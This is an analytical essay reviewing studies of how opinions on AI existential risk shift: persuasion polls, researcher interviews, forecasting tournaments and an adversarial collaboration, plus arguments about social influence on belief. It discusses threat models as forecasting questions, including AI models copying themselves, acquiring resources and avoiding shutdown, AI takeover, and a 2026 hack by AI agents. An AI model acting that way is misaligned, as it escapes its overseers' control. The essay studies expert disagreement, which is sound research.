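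The design probably inflates these numbers. Each person gave an estimate, watched or read a warning about AI, and then answered the same question again. Participants could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for, and there was no control group to show how much estimates change when people simply answer twice. Hoes and Gilardi avoided part of this problem by comparing separate groups. But a full interview with a professor contains more argument than five headlines do, so some of the difference may be real.

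The Observatory also found that items from trusted outlets tended to raise awareness more. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. This is consistent with informational influence, since a report is better evidence when its source is reliable. But trust can't be the whole explanation, because Yudkowsky's article in *Time* raised the average estimate by 11 points, while another *Time* article raised it by only about 4. With 50 readers for each item, some of that difference could be due to chance.

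The measured change in opinion depends at least as much on how researchers ask about it as on what they show people. Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that after about three minutes of material, 79% of respondents said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These respondents were judging their own change of mind, and people who have just seen a warning find it hard to say it had no effect on them. Researchers find smaller changes when they ask for a number before and after the material.

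### Which arguments persuade

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll of about 500 Americans. They gave a probability that very advanced AI would lead to humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read a single argument, and then answered again. The poll used ten arguments that AI is dangerous and an eleventh text as a control. The control was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only point was that AI could contribute a lot to music production.

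The ten real arguments raised the estimate by about 1.3 points on average. Of the 500 people polled, 20% (about 100) raised their estimates, 15% (about 75) lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. If the arguments had no effect, a split at least this uneven between raised and lowered estimates would occur about 7% of the time.

The music text was irrelevant, yet it was better at raising estimates than two of the real arguments, and readers found only two of the eleven texts more compelling. Some participants were evidently not following closely. One rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. If people respond to an irrelevant text almost as they do to a real one, much of the change in opinion in studies like this is noise, or a reaction to being told that something is an argument.

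The results weren't entirely random, since the arguments that the researchers considered worst did roughly worst. The most effective arguments described familiar human processes getting out of control, such as technology changing too fast or dangerous tools spreading. Arguments about AI systems as a new and hostile kind of agent were less effective, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst. One reader suggested that this may be because the text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. The participants' own average was 24% and their median 11%, so many of those who deferred to the experts would have had to lower their estimate. If so, the argument failed to raise concern because people treated the experts' opinion as evidence.

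In an early round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments beneath each argument, and 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The two rounds had different participants and the first group was small, but this is some of the best evidence in the section on the effect of one-sided exposure. Readers who see only the case for danger will tend to raise their estimates, but they might have lowered them if they had also seen the replies.

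Campaigners want to know which message would get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of six themes overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

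This measures which messages people prefer, not what they believe. A warehouse worker may choose the message about jobs because it is about her, while thinking extinction just as likely as other respondents do. The method also makes people choose between messages, so a theme can come last even if everyone finds it fairly convincing. Yudkowsky's article could well raise people's estimates by 11 points even if its message is a poor way to get them to sign a petition.

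Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to engage with dangers that have no link to their own lives. They didn't test either explanation. They also suggest that most people in AI safety are unusual in having taken warnings of extinction seriously when they first heard them. If they're right, a book that draws some readers into the field can put off many more.

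### Conversations with 97 researchers

None of these studies followed people for more than a short time, but Vael Gates followed AI researchers for longer. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) describes interviews with 97 of them in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates argued that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Gates asked the researchers whether each argument seemed valid, then discussed the reasons for their answers with them.

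Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are high percentages for a single conversation, especially with people who had technical expertise and opinions of their own.

The lasting effect is less clear. The question allowed only yes or no, so a researcher who had since found a better objection could truthfully answer yes. Whether people had accepted the two arguments in the interview didn't help to predict who would later report an effect, which is one reason not to treat 51% as the share whom Gates convinced. Some may also have answered yes out of politeness, since the person asking had spent an hour talking to them. Nobody emailed a similar group of researchers who hadn't been interviewed to ask whether their beliefs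 had also changed that spring.

The best predictor of whether people reported a lasting effect months later was whether they had said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Of the 58 people asked this in the interview, 24 said yes, although Gates notes that this share is inflated because of who was asked. The correlation makes it less likely that the later answers were mere courtesy, though a courteous person could have said yes both times.

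Gates also saw hints that the interview had more effect on researchers who were new to AI safety, but found it hard to tell. Such a pattern would match the Harvard audience. The people who took new action at work are harder to explain, because none of them had said in the interview that they would be interested in doing alignment research.

An hour's conversation may influence people more than a few pages of text because the other person can respond to their particular objections. That might be why Gates's interviews seem to have had more effect than the short readings in Field's experiment. But Gates asked only whether the interviews had a lasting effect on people, so we can't compare the two results directly.

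Gates also found that researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities and to have a higher h-index, which measures how often other researchers cite someone's work. This complicates the idea that better researchers are more sceptical. Able researchers may judge the arguments better, or the subject may already have been more respectable in leading departments, which would make this another case of social influence. The result could also be due to chance, since Gates examined a great many correlations without adjusting for the number.

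### From a changed answer to a settled view

The Observatory's surveys offer an indirect clue about how long these effects last. At the start of each study, participants named the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. In April 2023, 12% mentioned AI before seeing any material. After one article or video, about 30% to 52% of participants, depending on the item, either mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that a year later, only 15% of a new group mentioned AI unprompted.

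That year was full of news about AI. If one article had a lasting effect of the size the Observatory measured, and most Americans had read one, the share should have risen by far more than three points. So either the effect fades, or few people read such articles to the end, or the experiment made participants more likely to name AI than they would have been at home. The share later rose to 24% and then 34%. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tentatively attributes this rise to faster progress in AI and the incidents of the summer, together with the attention they received. But the series is rough, according to the earlier post, because some participants don't take the questions seriously.

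Even a lasting effect would explain only a small part of what people now believe. Suppose one American in five watched a video that raised their estimate by eight points, and half of the rise lasted. The national average would go up by less than one point. Further videos would add something, but probably less each time, because the Harvard talk had little effect on people who had already heard a great deal. People in AI Impacts' poll gave an average of 24% before reading any arguments. Most of that 24% must have other sources, such as films, years of news, friends or a general distrust of technology, and some of it may only reflect how people use percentages.

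A single exposure may still matter enormously to some people, even if it has little effect on the group as a whole. An average rise of six points can hide one person who goes from 5% to 50%, joins a reading group and ends up in the field. Experiments with a few hundred people and no follow-up can't identify such a person.

A change of opinion does not show that the new opinion is better founded. An audience can change its mind because the argument is good, because the speaker is fluent, or because it heard only one side. To tell these apart, researchers need to vary the quality of the argument and see whether people notice. AI Impacts came closest to doing this, and its participants noticed the differences in quality only a little.

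The same doubt applies to sceptics. None of these studies tested a sceptical lecture on a worried audience, but the 21 participants who lowered their estimates after reading counterarguments suggest that such a lecture would lower estimates too. Those counterarguments were brief notes under someone else's case, and participants had perhaps a minute to judge them.

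## What weeks of study and argument do to opinion

Forecasters and experts who spent weeks or months on the same arguments about AI risk ended almost as far apart as they began. This weakens the idea that they disagree because one side hasn't heard the arguments. It is harder to say what does divide them, since most already had well-developed views when the studies started.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

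From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats such as AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. According to the institute's post on the tournament, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group, then worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's reasoning. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, so participants had a reason to explain their reasoning well.

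Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarise the results for AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

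The people counted as experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and existential risk researchers at think tanks. They were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological threats, though by a smaller factor. Part of the gap may therefore come from who chooses to study disasters and have little to do with AI. Superforecasters are used to short-term questions, where predicting no dramatic change is usually right.

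Critics offered other explanations for the stalemate. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before the study, and couldn't absorb them in two months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant said the teams had become less engaged over time, and another hadn't noticed anyone with much expertise in machine learning. Others suspected that the experts had spent too long talking to people who shared their outlook. The institute designed a second study partly to test these explanations.

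### Eight weeks with the other side

The second study, which ran in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's position fairly and to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. The institute published its full report in March 2024, and an article followed in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

The institute chose eleven "sceptics" from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the "concerned" group, the institute wanted eleven people who would probably put the risk above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists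 who knew about AI. Many of the referrals came through the effective altruism community. The two groups therefore differed in training and social circle as well as in opinion.

Before the debate, the sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views. Between calls, they argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. If the sceptics had simply been unfamiliar with the case for concern, their estimates of the risk should have risen a good deal.

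| Estimated chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Each median moved by a fifth of its starting value. The gap in percentage points also shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The concerned group's final median was still more than 160 times that of the sceptics.

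Debate explains little of this movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited the political response to AI, as GPT-4 had just come out and governments and the public were starting to react. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. One now thought AI was more likely to take over than to wipe people out, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. No comparison group spent the same two months doing something else, so we don't know how much the estimates would have changed without the project.

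The participant who moved towards expecting a takeover shows how much the definition of existential catastrophe affects the forecasts. Here it meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Someone who expected AI to seize control but leave most people alive therefore had to give a low probability. AI Impacts' question to researchers, by contrast, also included permanent disempowerment.

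The two groups also disagreed about the chance of a catastrophe that some people might survive. The institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. Critics' explanation was that participants hadn't engaged or understood enough, so at the end of the project everyone had to name the best arguments on each side. The two groups' answers matched well. Sceptics said that extinction would require many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for danger is mostly theoretical, and that 2100 is too soon. Concerned participants listed much the same arguments for the sceptics' side. Both groups also gave similar reasons for worry, including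 the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and companies' incentives to be careless.

One concerned participant, called Yael in the report, gave "Extinction looks conjunctive" (many things must all go wrong) as a strong sceptical argument and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" (many things must all go right) as a strong argument for concern. Carlsmith's six-step calculation has the same ambiguity. Someone who starts from a safe world and multiplies the probabilities of the failures needed for disaster gets a low risk, while someone who starts from a dangerous world and multiplies the probabilities of the safeguards needed for survival gets a high one. Yael understood both ways of reasoning, but that doesn't settle which one to use.

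Summarising an argument is easier than seeing why someone finds it convincing. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, but some participants still thought the others had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against the critics' explanation as moderate. That seems fair for these 22 people, but the study provides no evidence about researchers who have never spent thirty hours on the subject.

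### What evidence would move them

If the groups disagreed mainly about what AI will do in the next few years, their views would soon converge as events unfolded. To test this second explanation, participants looked for cruxes, the idea behind the "double crux" exercise at the AIRCS workshops. In this study, a crux was a question whose answer would be known, usually by 2030, and would change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100.

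Participants and organisers came up with about 250 questions. The institute asked for ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and about an hour's work on each of four questions. Participants estimated how likely the event in a question was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe should be if the event didn't happen. They could do this because a consistent person's current estimate equals the average of her estimates with and without the event, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is.

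The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off when operating "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues explain the crux's effect through Yael and a sceptic called Blake, who disagreed about it in a typical way.

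| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If evaluators find the abilities, Yael's estimate will jump and Blake's will hardly move, so the gap between them will widen. If they don't, Yael will worry a little less and the gap will narrow. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two forecasts of the finding into a single probability of about 22% and used it to weight the two outcomes. The expected gap is then about one point smaller than the current gap. On their logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%.

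Even this modest reduction depends on who is right about the evaluators. On average, the gap will shrink by about 8% if Blake's 15% is correct, but it will not shrink if Yael's 31.5% is correct, because Yael's current estimate already allows for both outcomes.

People who put the risk low should expect their estimates to change only slightly, however open-minded they are, so the 5% doesn't measure stubbornness. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that she will later put it above 1%, because her estimate would then already have to be higher than 0.1%. The median sceptic would raise the estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely, with a median probability of 1%.

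Some popular topics of debate made no difference to the median person in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year, whether the government would require tests before companies release AI systems, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. The wording of some questions may have been at fault. For example, both groups thought instrumental convergence was important, but two questions about it had no effect on either group's median.

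### Whose change of mind would count

Each group's most informative question with an answer by 2030 was about the future opinions of people like its own members. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Nate Soares and Neel Nanda, would say they had halved their estimates. The sceptics' question was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

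| Median estimate of catastrophe if this happens by 2030, and if it doesn't | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 6%, otherwise 32% | 0.10%, otherwise 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster reaches 5% | 28%, otherwise 17% | 1%, otherwise 0.02% |

There is good reason to find such news informative, because by 2030 a trusted colleague will have reacted to everything that has happened since 2023, including events nobody thought to ask about then, whereas a METR test covers only a few abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore think the influence is more likely to be informational than normative. They say that if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds, surprising new information has probably come to light. They leave separating the two kinds of influence to future work.

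The participants were also predicting what they would think after hearing some news, and didn't have to please anyone in person. This makes the paper's interpretation more plausible, though people may not be good at predicting why they would follow their friends.

Informational influence doesn't explain why each group trusted the people it did. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they would not change their estimates at all if the alignment researchers became much less worried. One sceptic, Gus, said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure that a change in their views should. His position is consistent, because if their judgement is unreliable, he shouldn't trust it only when they become less worried. But he would need evidence that it is unreliable, beyond the fact that they disagree with him.

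The two questions also described opposite hypothetical changes in opinion. One was about superforecasters becoming more worried, and the other about alignment researchers becoming less worried. A concerned participant at 25% has much more room to lower their estimate than a sceptic at 0.1%. To compare whom each side trusts, the institute would need to ask about both groups of peers changing their views in the same direction.

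### Agreement over a thousand years

A third possibility was that the groups disagreed about the more distant future. At a participant's suggestion, the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When at least one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
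|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time up to 3023 | 40% | 30% |

These are medians, so the separate periods need not add up to the last row. The two groups' totals are close, but the concerned group expected almost all of the danger this century, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the whole period.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* concludes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. That is accurate, but much of the agreement comes from counting a longer list of outcomes than existential catastrophe alone. For the period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 7.6% for the longer list and about 0.1% for existential catastrophe. The sceptics also thought it more likely than the concerned group did (4% against 2%) that people would misuse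 AI in ways that make human life much worse.

Agreement about the year 3023 is also easy to reach. Nobody will check these forecasts, and so much could happen by then that thoughtful people may choose middling numbers. Many participants said that people should be humble about long-term forecasts.

The forecasts for this century are more useful because they show where the two groups' expectations diverge. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work (the sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%). They disagreed about when, or whether, AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

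The sceptics gave several reasons for this delay of more than three centuries. They thought that the last few per cent of tasks might be the most important and still need people, much as self-driving cars struggle with rare situations. They expected robots to lag behind software, and believed an AI would need physical abilities to gain power over physical resources. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of cost, a coordinated decision or some other reason.

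### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues also connect the disagreement to broader worldviews. The sceptics tended to reason that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is very unlikely to end suddenly. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out when humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

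The conditional forecasts fit this description. Participants considered how their estimates would change if most people who had carefully studied a theoretical solution to alignment agreed that it should work. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 2%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. But a demonstration of dangerous abilities in real models would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten.

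Both approaches are reasonable. Most predictions of upheaval fail, but a danger without precedent can't have a track record. How people acquire one approach or the other is less clear. A superforecaster may have learned to trust historical frequencies because they worked on hundreds of questions, or she may have become a superforecaster because she already trusted them. Calling the disagreement a difference in "worldview" describes it at a deeper level, but doesn't explain whether it came from people's study, the people around them or their temperament.

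### Who has been more accurate

If one approach is better, it should eventually produce better forecasts. The scores that the Forecasting Research Institute has published so far show that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
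| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. If experts generally expect the technologies in their field to advance quickly, that would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect optimism about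 technology as well as an understanding of AI.

The four AI results are also less independent than they look and are closer to one surprise than four, since language models that improve faster than expected will tend to do better on all of these tests. Across all 38 questions with answers so far, the experts had no overall advantage, and individual forecasters did not beat simple rules such as "nothing will change" or "the current trend will continue". These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

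Participants' accuracy on short-term forecasts had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the accuracy scores give us little reason to prefer one group's estimate of extinction risk.

Accuracy about AI progress matters to one part of the argument. People who reject the risk because they think 2100 is too soon should become less confident if AI keeps advancing faster than they predicted. But we can't tell from the speed of progress whether an advanced AI would develop dangerous goals, or whether people could stop it if it did. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, while the concerned group gave it 10%. Yet the sceptics said this would barely change their view of the risk, with a median estimate of catastrophe of 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't.

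We would learn more from questions about steps in a particular path to danger than from exam scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts from a survey that helps track one such path, in which AI automates AI research, abilities surge and a range of risks follows. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute was also preparing a panel to follow experts' predictions of AI progress over several years. A panel can show whether the same experts raise their estimates after being surprised, which the AI Impacts surveys can't do because the respondents change from round to round. Most of the cruxes and the next batch of tournament questions will have answers in 2030.

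The 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents offers an earlier test of the sceptics, since it was closer to the real-world demonstration they had asked for. It did not meet the conditions in the METR question, which also required models to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute could ask the same eleven sceptics for new estimates. If their estimates hadn't changed at all, their stated demand for demonstrations would look less sincere.

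### Why so little changed

Part of the answer may be that the institute chose people with firm, well-reasoned views, and that all the sceptics had just spent months on the tournament. Arguments may have more effect on people who are still making up their minds, like the newcomers in the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed.

The details are also uncertain because each group had only eleven people. The institute asked the METR question twice, with slightly different wording. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of a positive finding was 40% when they had ten minutes and 25% when they had an hour. That difference makes it unwise to rely on the exact ranking of the cruxes. But sample size can't explain the main result, because the much larger tournament also produced little convergence, even though its organisers did not pair people for their opposite views on AI.

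It isn't unusual for an adversarial collaboration to end without a winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) covers 29 scholars who took part in 13 such projects on other subjects. Asked whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. All of them had completed their projects, so the sample excludes people who gave up in frustration. Compared with these scholars, the AI forecasters don't look exceptionally stubborn. Scientists who can run an experiment together also have an advantage over forecasters who must wait until 2100 to find out who was right.

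The evidence may allow very different estimates of AI risk. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares the risk to rolling a die with some faces hidden. You know that one face has a star and that three others might. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six, and arguing won't reveal the hidden faces. Two people with the same information may give different numbers because they fill in the gaps differently.

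The participants' views on economic growth show this kind of ambiguity. Ten of the 22 said that if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, they would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Eight said they would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some reasoned that people must have such productive AI under control, and others that AI this powerful would be dangerous. Both groups were split, so loyalty to one's side can't explain the difference. Real ambiguity could also explain why the debate clarified the disagreement without ending it. But ambiguity alone doesn't explain why superforecasters resolve it one way and people from the AI safety community another.

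Social loyalty would explain that pattern, and the study may have encouraged such loyalty. The organisers divided people into two camps, and participants wrote about the "risk-skeptic team" and the "risk-concerned team". Moderators had to step in a few times when discussions became combative. Blake complained that the concerned side spent too much time "in silos that lack ideological diversity". The same complaint could apply to the skeptics. Nine of the eleven were superforecasters, and the most persuasive news for the group would be that other superforecasters had changed their minds.

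Yet the camps were far from uniform. At the end, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned camp put it at 2.4%. The sceptics' estimates differed by a factor of 20,000. Several sceptics disliked being called sceptics. Gus said that for his group "a 1% risk is a high risk", and Blake considered himself concerned. People who mainly wanted to fit in with their camp would probably have given more similar numbers and defended the label.

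Loyalty could affect whose arguments people take seriously, even if it doesn't determine their estimates. Researchers could test this by replacing the names and affiliations on arguments with false ones assigned at random. If a sceptic rated the same argument as stronger when she believed a superforecaster had written it, her trust in the author would be affecting how she judged the reasoning. Concerned participants could take the same test with arguments attributed to alignment researchers.

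## Whether a social origin counts against a belief

Social experience can weaken the support for a belief in ways the believer doesn't notice. She may be reassured that nearly everyone who studies the subject agrees with her, when the people who disagreed have stopped studying it. She may treat the agreement of ten friends as ten independent pieces of evidence, when all ten got their view from the same book. But people learn most of what they know from others, so a social origin isn't enough to discredit a belief.

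### When doubters leave early

The economist Philip Trammell has described how most people who know a case well can come to believe it, whether or not it is sound. In his account, quoted at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, a person hears a first argument for an unusual claim and decides whether it is good enough to justify spending more time on the subject. If it is, she hears the next argument and decides again; otherwise she stops. Trammell assumes that how convincing an argument seems depends on its real strength plus a random error, so equally able people will stop at different points.

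Suppose the case has ten steps, 80% of the people who hear any step accept it, and 1,000 people hear the first.

| Step | Hear it | Reject it and leave | Accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| 5 | 410 | 82 | 328 |
| 10 | 134 | 27 | 107 |

In a survey of the 134 people who heard the whole case, 80% would say they believe it. But if all 1,000 people had to listen to the end, only 107 of them, or 11%, would accept every step.

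The 107 believers also have a misleading reason to feel secure. Four out of five people who heard any given step accepted it, so each doubter seems to have made an unusual mistake, even though nearly nine in ten people rejected some step.

This calculation removes a reason to trust the believers, but it doesn't show that their claim is false. If the ten steps formed a valid proof and readers wrongly rejected each step one time in five, the same 11% would accept the whole proof. An outsider would learn more from how many people dropped out than from the level of agreement among those who remained. If people accepted each step 90% of the time instead of 80%, the number who heard the last step would almost triple, from 134 to 387, while agreement among them would rise only from 80% to 90%. Surveys of people who work on AI safety rarely include those who lost interest.

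The 11% figure assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a person's verdict on one step doesn't help to predict her verdict on the next. Real people differ in how sympathetic they are to a whole line of thought. If the same 800 people accepted all ten steps, the full case would persuade 80% of the audience, as many as the first step alone. More realistically, suppose half of the audience accept each step with a probability of 95% and the other half with a probability of 65%. The first step still persuades 80% of people, but now 306 of the 1,000 would accept all ten. Among those who hear the last step, 94% accept it. So nearly everyone who hears the last step can accept it even if more than two thirds of people would reject the case after hearing it all.

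The model also simplifies how people behave. Someone who doubts a step in the argument for AI risk usually gives it a lower probability instead of leaving the discussion, and Arthur stayed at his workshop for four days without being convinced. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, suggests that people may engage with all the arguments at different rates and then lose patience with the whole subject, though he doesn't think this changes the result much.

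Another comment on the post quotes the writer 1a3orn, who argues that a movement with a weak claim near the beginning will hear fewer objections to its later claims. 1a3orn compares this to scam emails that open with an incredible story so that only gullible people reply. Nobody has to intend the effect, because groups with this structure may last longer. But this version works only if the independence assumption is false. If people's judgments of different steps were unrelated, an implausible opening would drive away future critics and future believers in equal proportion.

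The same filtering can happen among sceptics. A newsletter that argues every week that fears about AI are overblown might lose the readers it doesn't convince, so that after ten issues most of those who remain agree with the author. A machine learning laboratory can lose its worried researchers in a similar way. If 30 of its 100 researchers are worried, and half of them leave over a few years along with a tenth of the others, the worried share falls from 30% to 19% without anyone changing their mind.

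This filter probably explains more in some groups than in others. If it were strong, people who know the safety arguments should be far more worried than people who don't, but among AI researchers in general, familiarity and concern are only weakly linked. The filter more plausibly explains the views of people who have made a career of AI safety. Trammell's test would be to pick people at random and have them hear all the arguments. The sceptics who spent a median of 80 hours on the Forecasting Research Institute's project, and hardly changed their views, come closest to this, but the institute chose them for their scepticism rather than at random.

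Noosphere89, who wrote the post, adds that in some fields a few people are so much more able than everyone else that a small, isolated group could be right even though most outsiders can't follow its reasoning. To an outsider, such a group looks just like one that has lost its critics. But a passage quoted in the post suggests that machine learning depends less on such rare ability than pure mathematics or theoretical physics does, because experiments and engineering have mattered so much. If so, many competent researchers should be able to follow a sound case for AI risk, and a lack of ability is a poor explanation for why they reject it.

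### Ten opinions from one book

Agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems when people get their opinions from the same source. Suppose a woman starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a claim is true, or about 0.1%. She then hears that ten people believe it, and each of them is twice as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. If their opinions are independent, each one doubles the odds, so all ten multiply the odds by 1,024 and her estimate should rise to just over 50%. If all ten took their opinion from one book without checking it, their agreement may only double the odds once, and her estimate should then rise to about 0.2%.

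Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, an article on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, derives this result from probability theory. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be two people who believe it. Learning that both believe it should multiply the odds of H by:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

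The right-hand bracket measures what Y adds. A disciple who copies everything X believes will always agree, whether X is right or wrong, so the bracket equals 1 and the disciple adds nothing. The bracket also equals 1 for someone who follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. But if Y would agree with X 80% of the time when X was right and 50% of the time when X was wrong, hearing that Y agrees should multiply the odds by a further 1.6.

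People who learned from the same book can therefore still count as more than one witness. Goldman describes two ways this could happen. The second person may have separate evidence, like another eyewitness or another experiment. Or the second person may start from the first person's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only after answering them. Agreement among ten readers who would have noticed a bad argument is much stronger evidence than agreement among ten who wouldn't, though all of them may miss an objection that the book leaves out.

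The same calculation applies to sceptics. If ten forecasters all put the risk low because dramatic predictions usually fail, their agreement is no stronger as evidence than that one reason. Goldman thinks such dependence is widespread in research, because two experts who never influenced each other have often learned from the same third person. A small group with separate evidence can therefore outweigh a large group that shares its evidence. Three independent opinions that each double the odds together multiply them by eight, more than the ten readers of one book do.

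Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that it is often a bad idea to decide by counting the experts on each side, but denies that dependent opinions never add anything. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. It is easy to imagine a follower whose opinion would count. Suppose Y rejected several unreliable writers before settling on X. Y now repeats whatever X writes, but Y's choice of X is some evidence that X is reliable. In Goldman's formula, Y would be more likely to agree with X when X was right than when X was wrong, so the right-hand bracket would be above 1. The arithmetic would still hold, but fewer people would be mere followers than one might think.

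#### Information cascades

People can also copy each other even when they all reason well. In an information cascade, each person sees what earlier people concluded but not their evidence. Once enough of them agree, it makes sense for later people to ignore their own evidence and go along.

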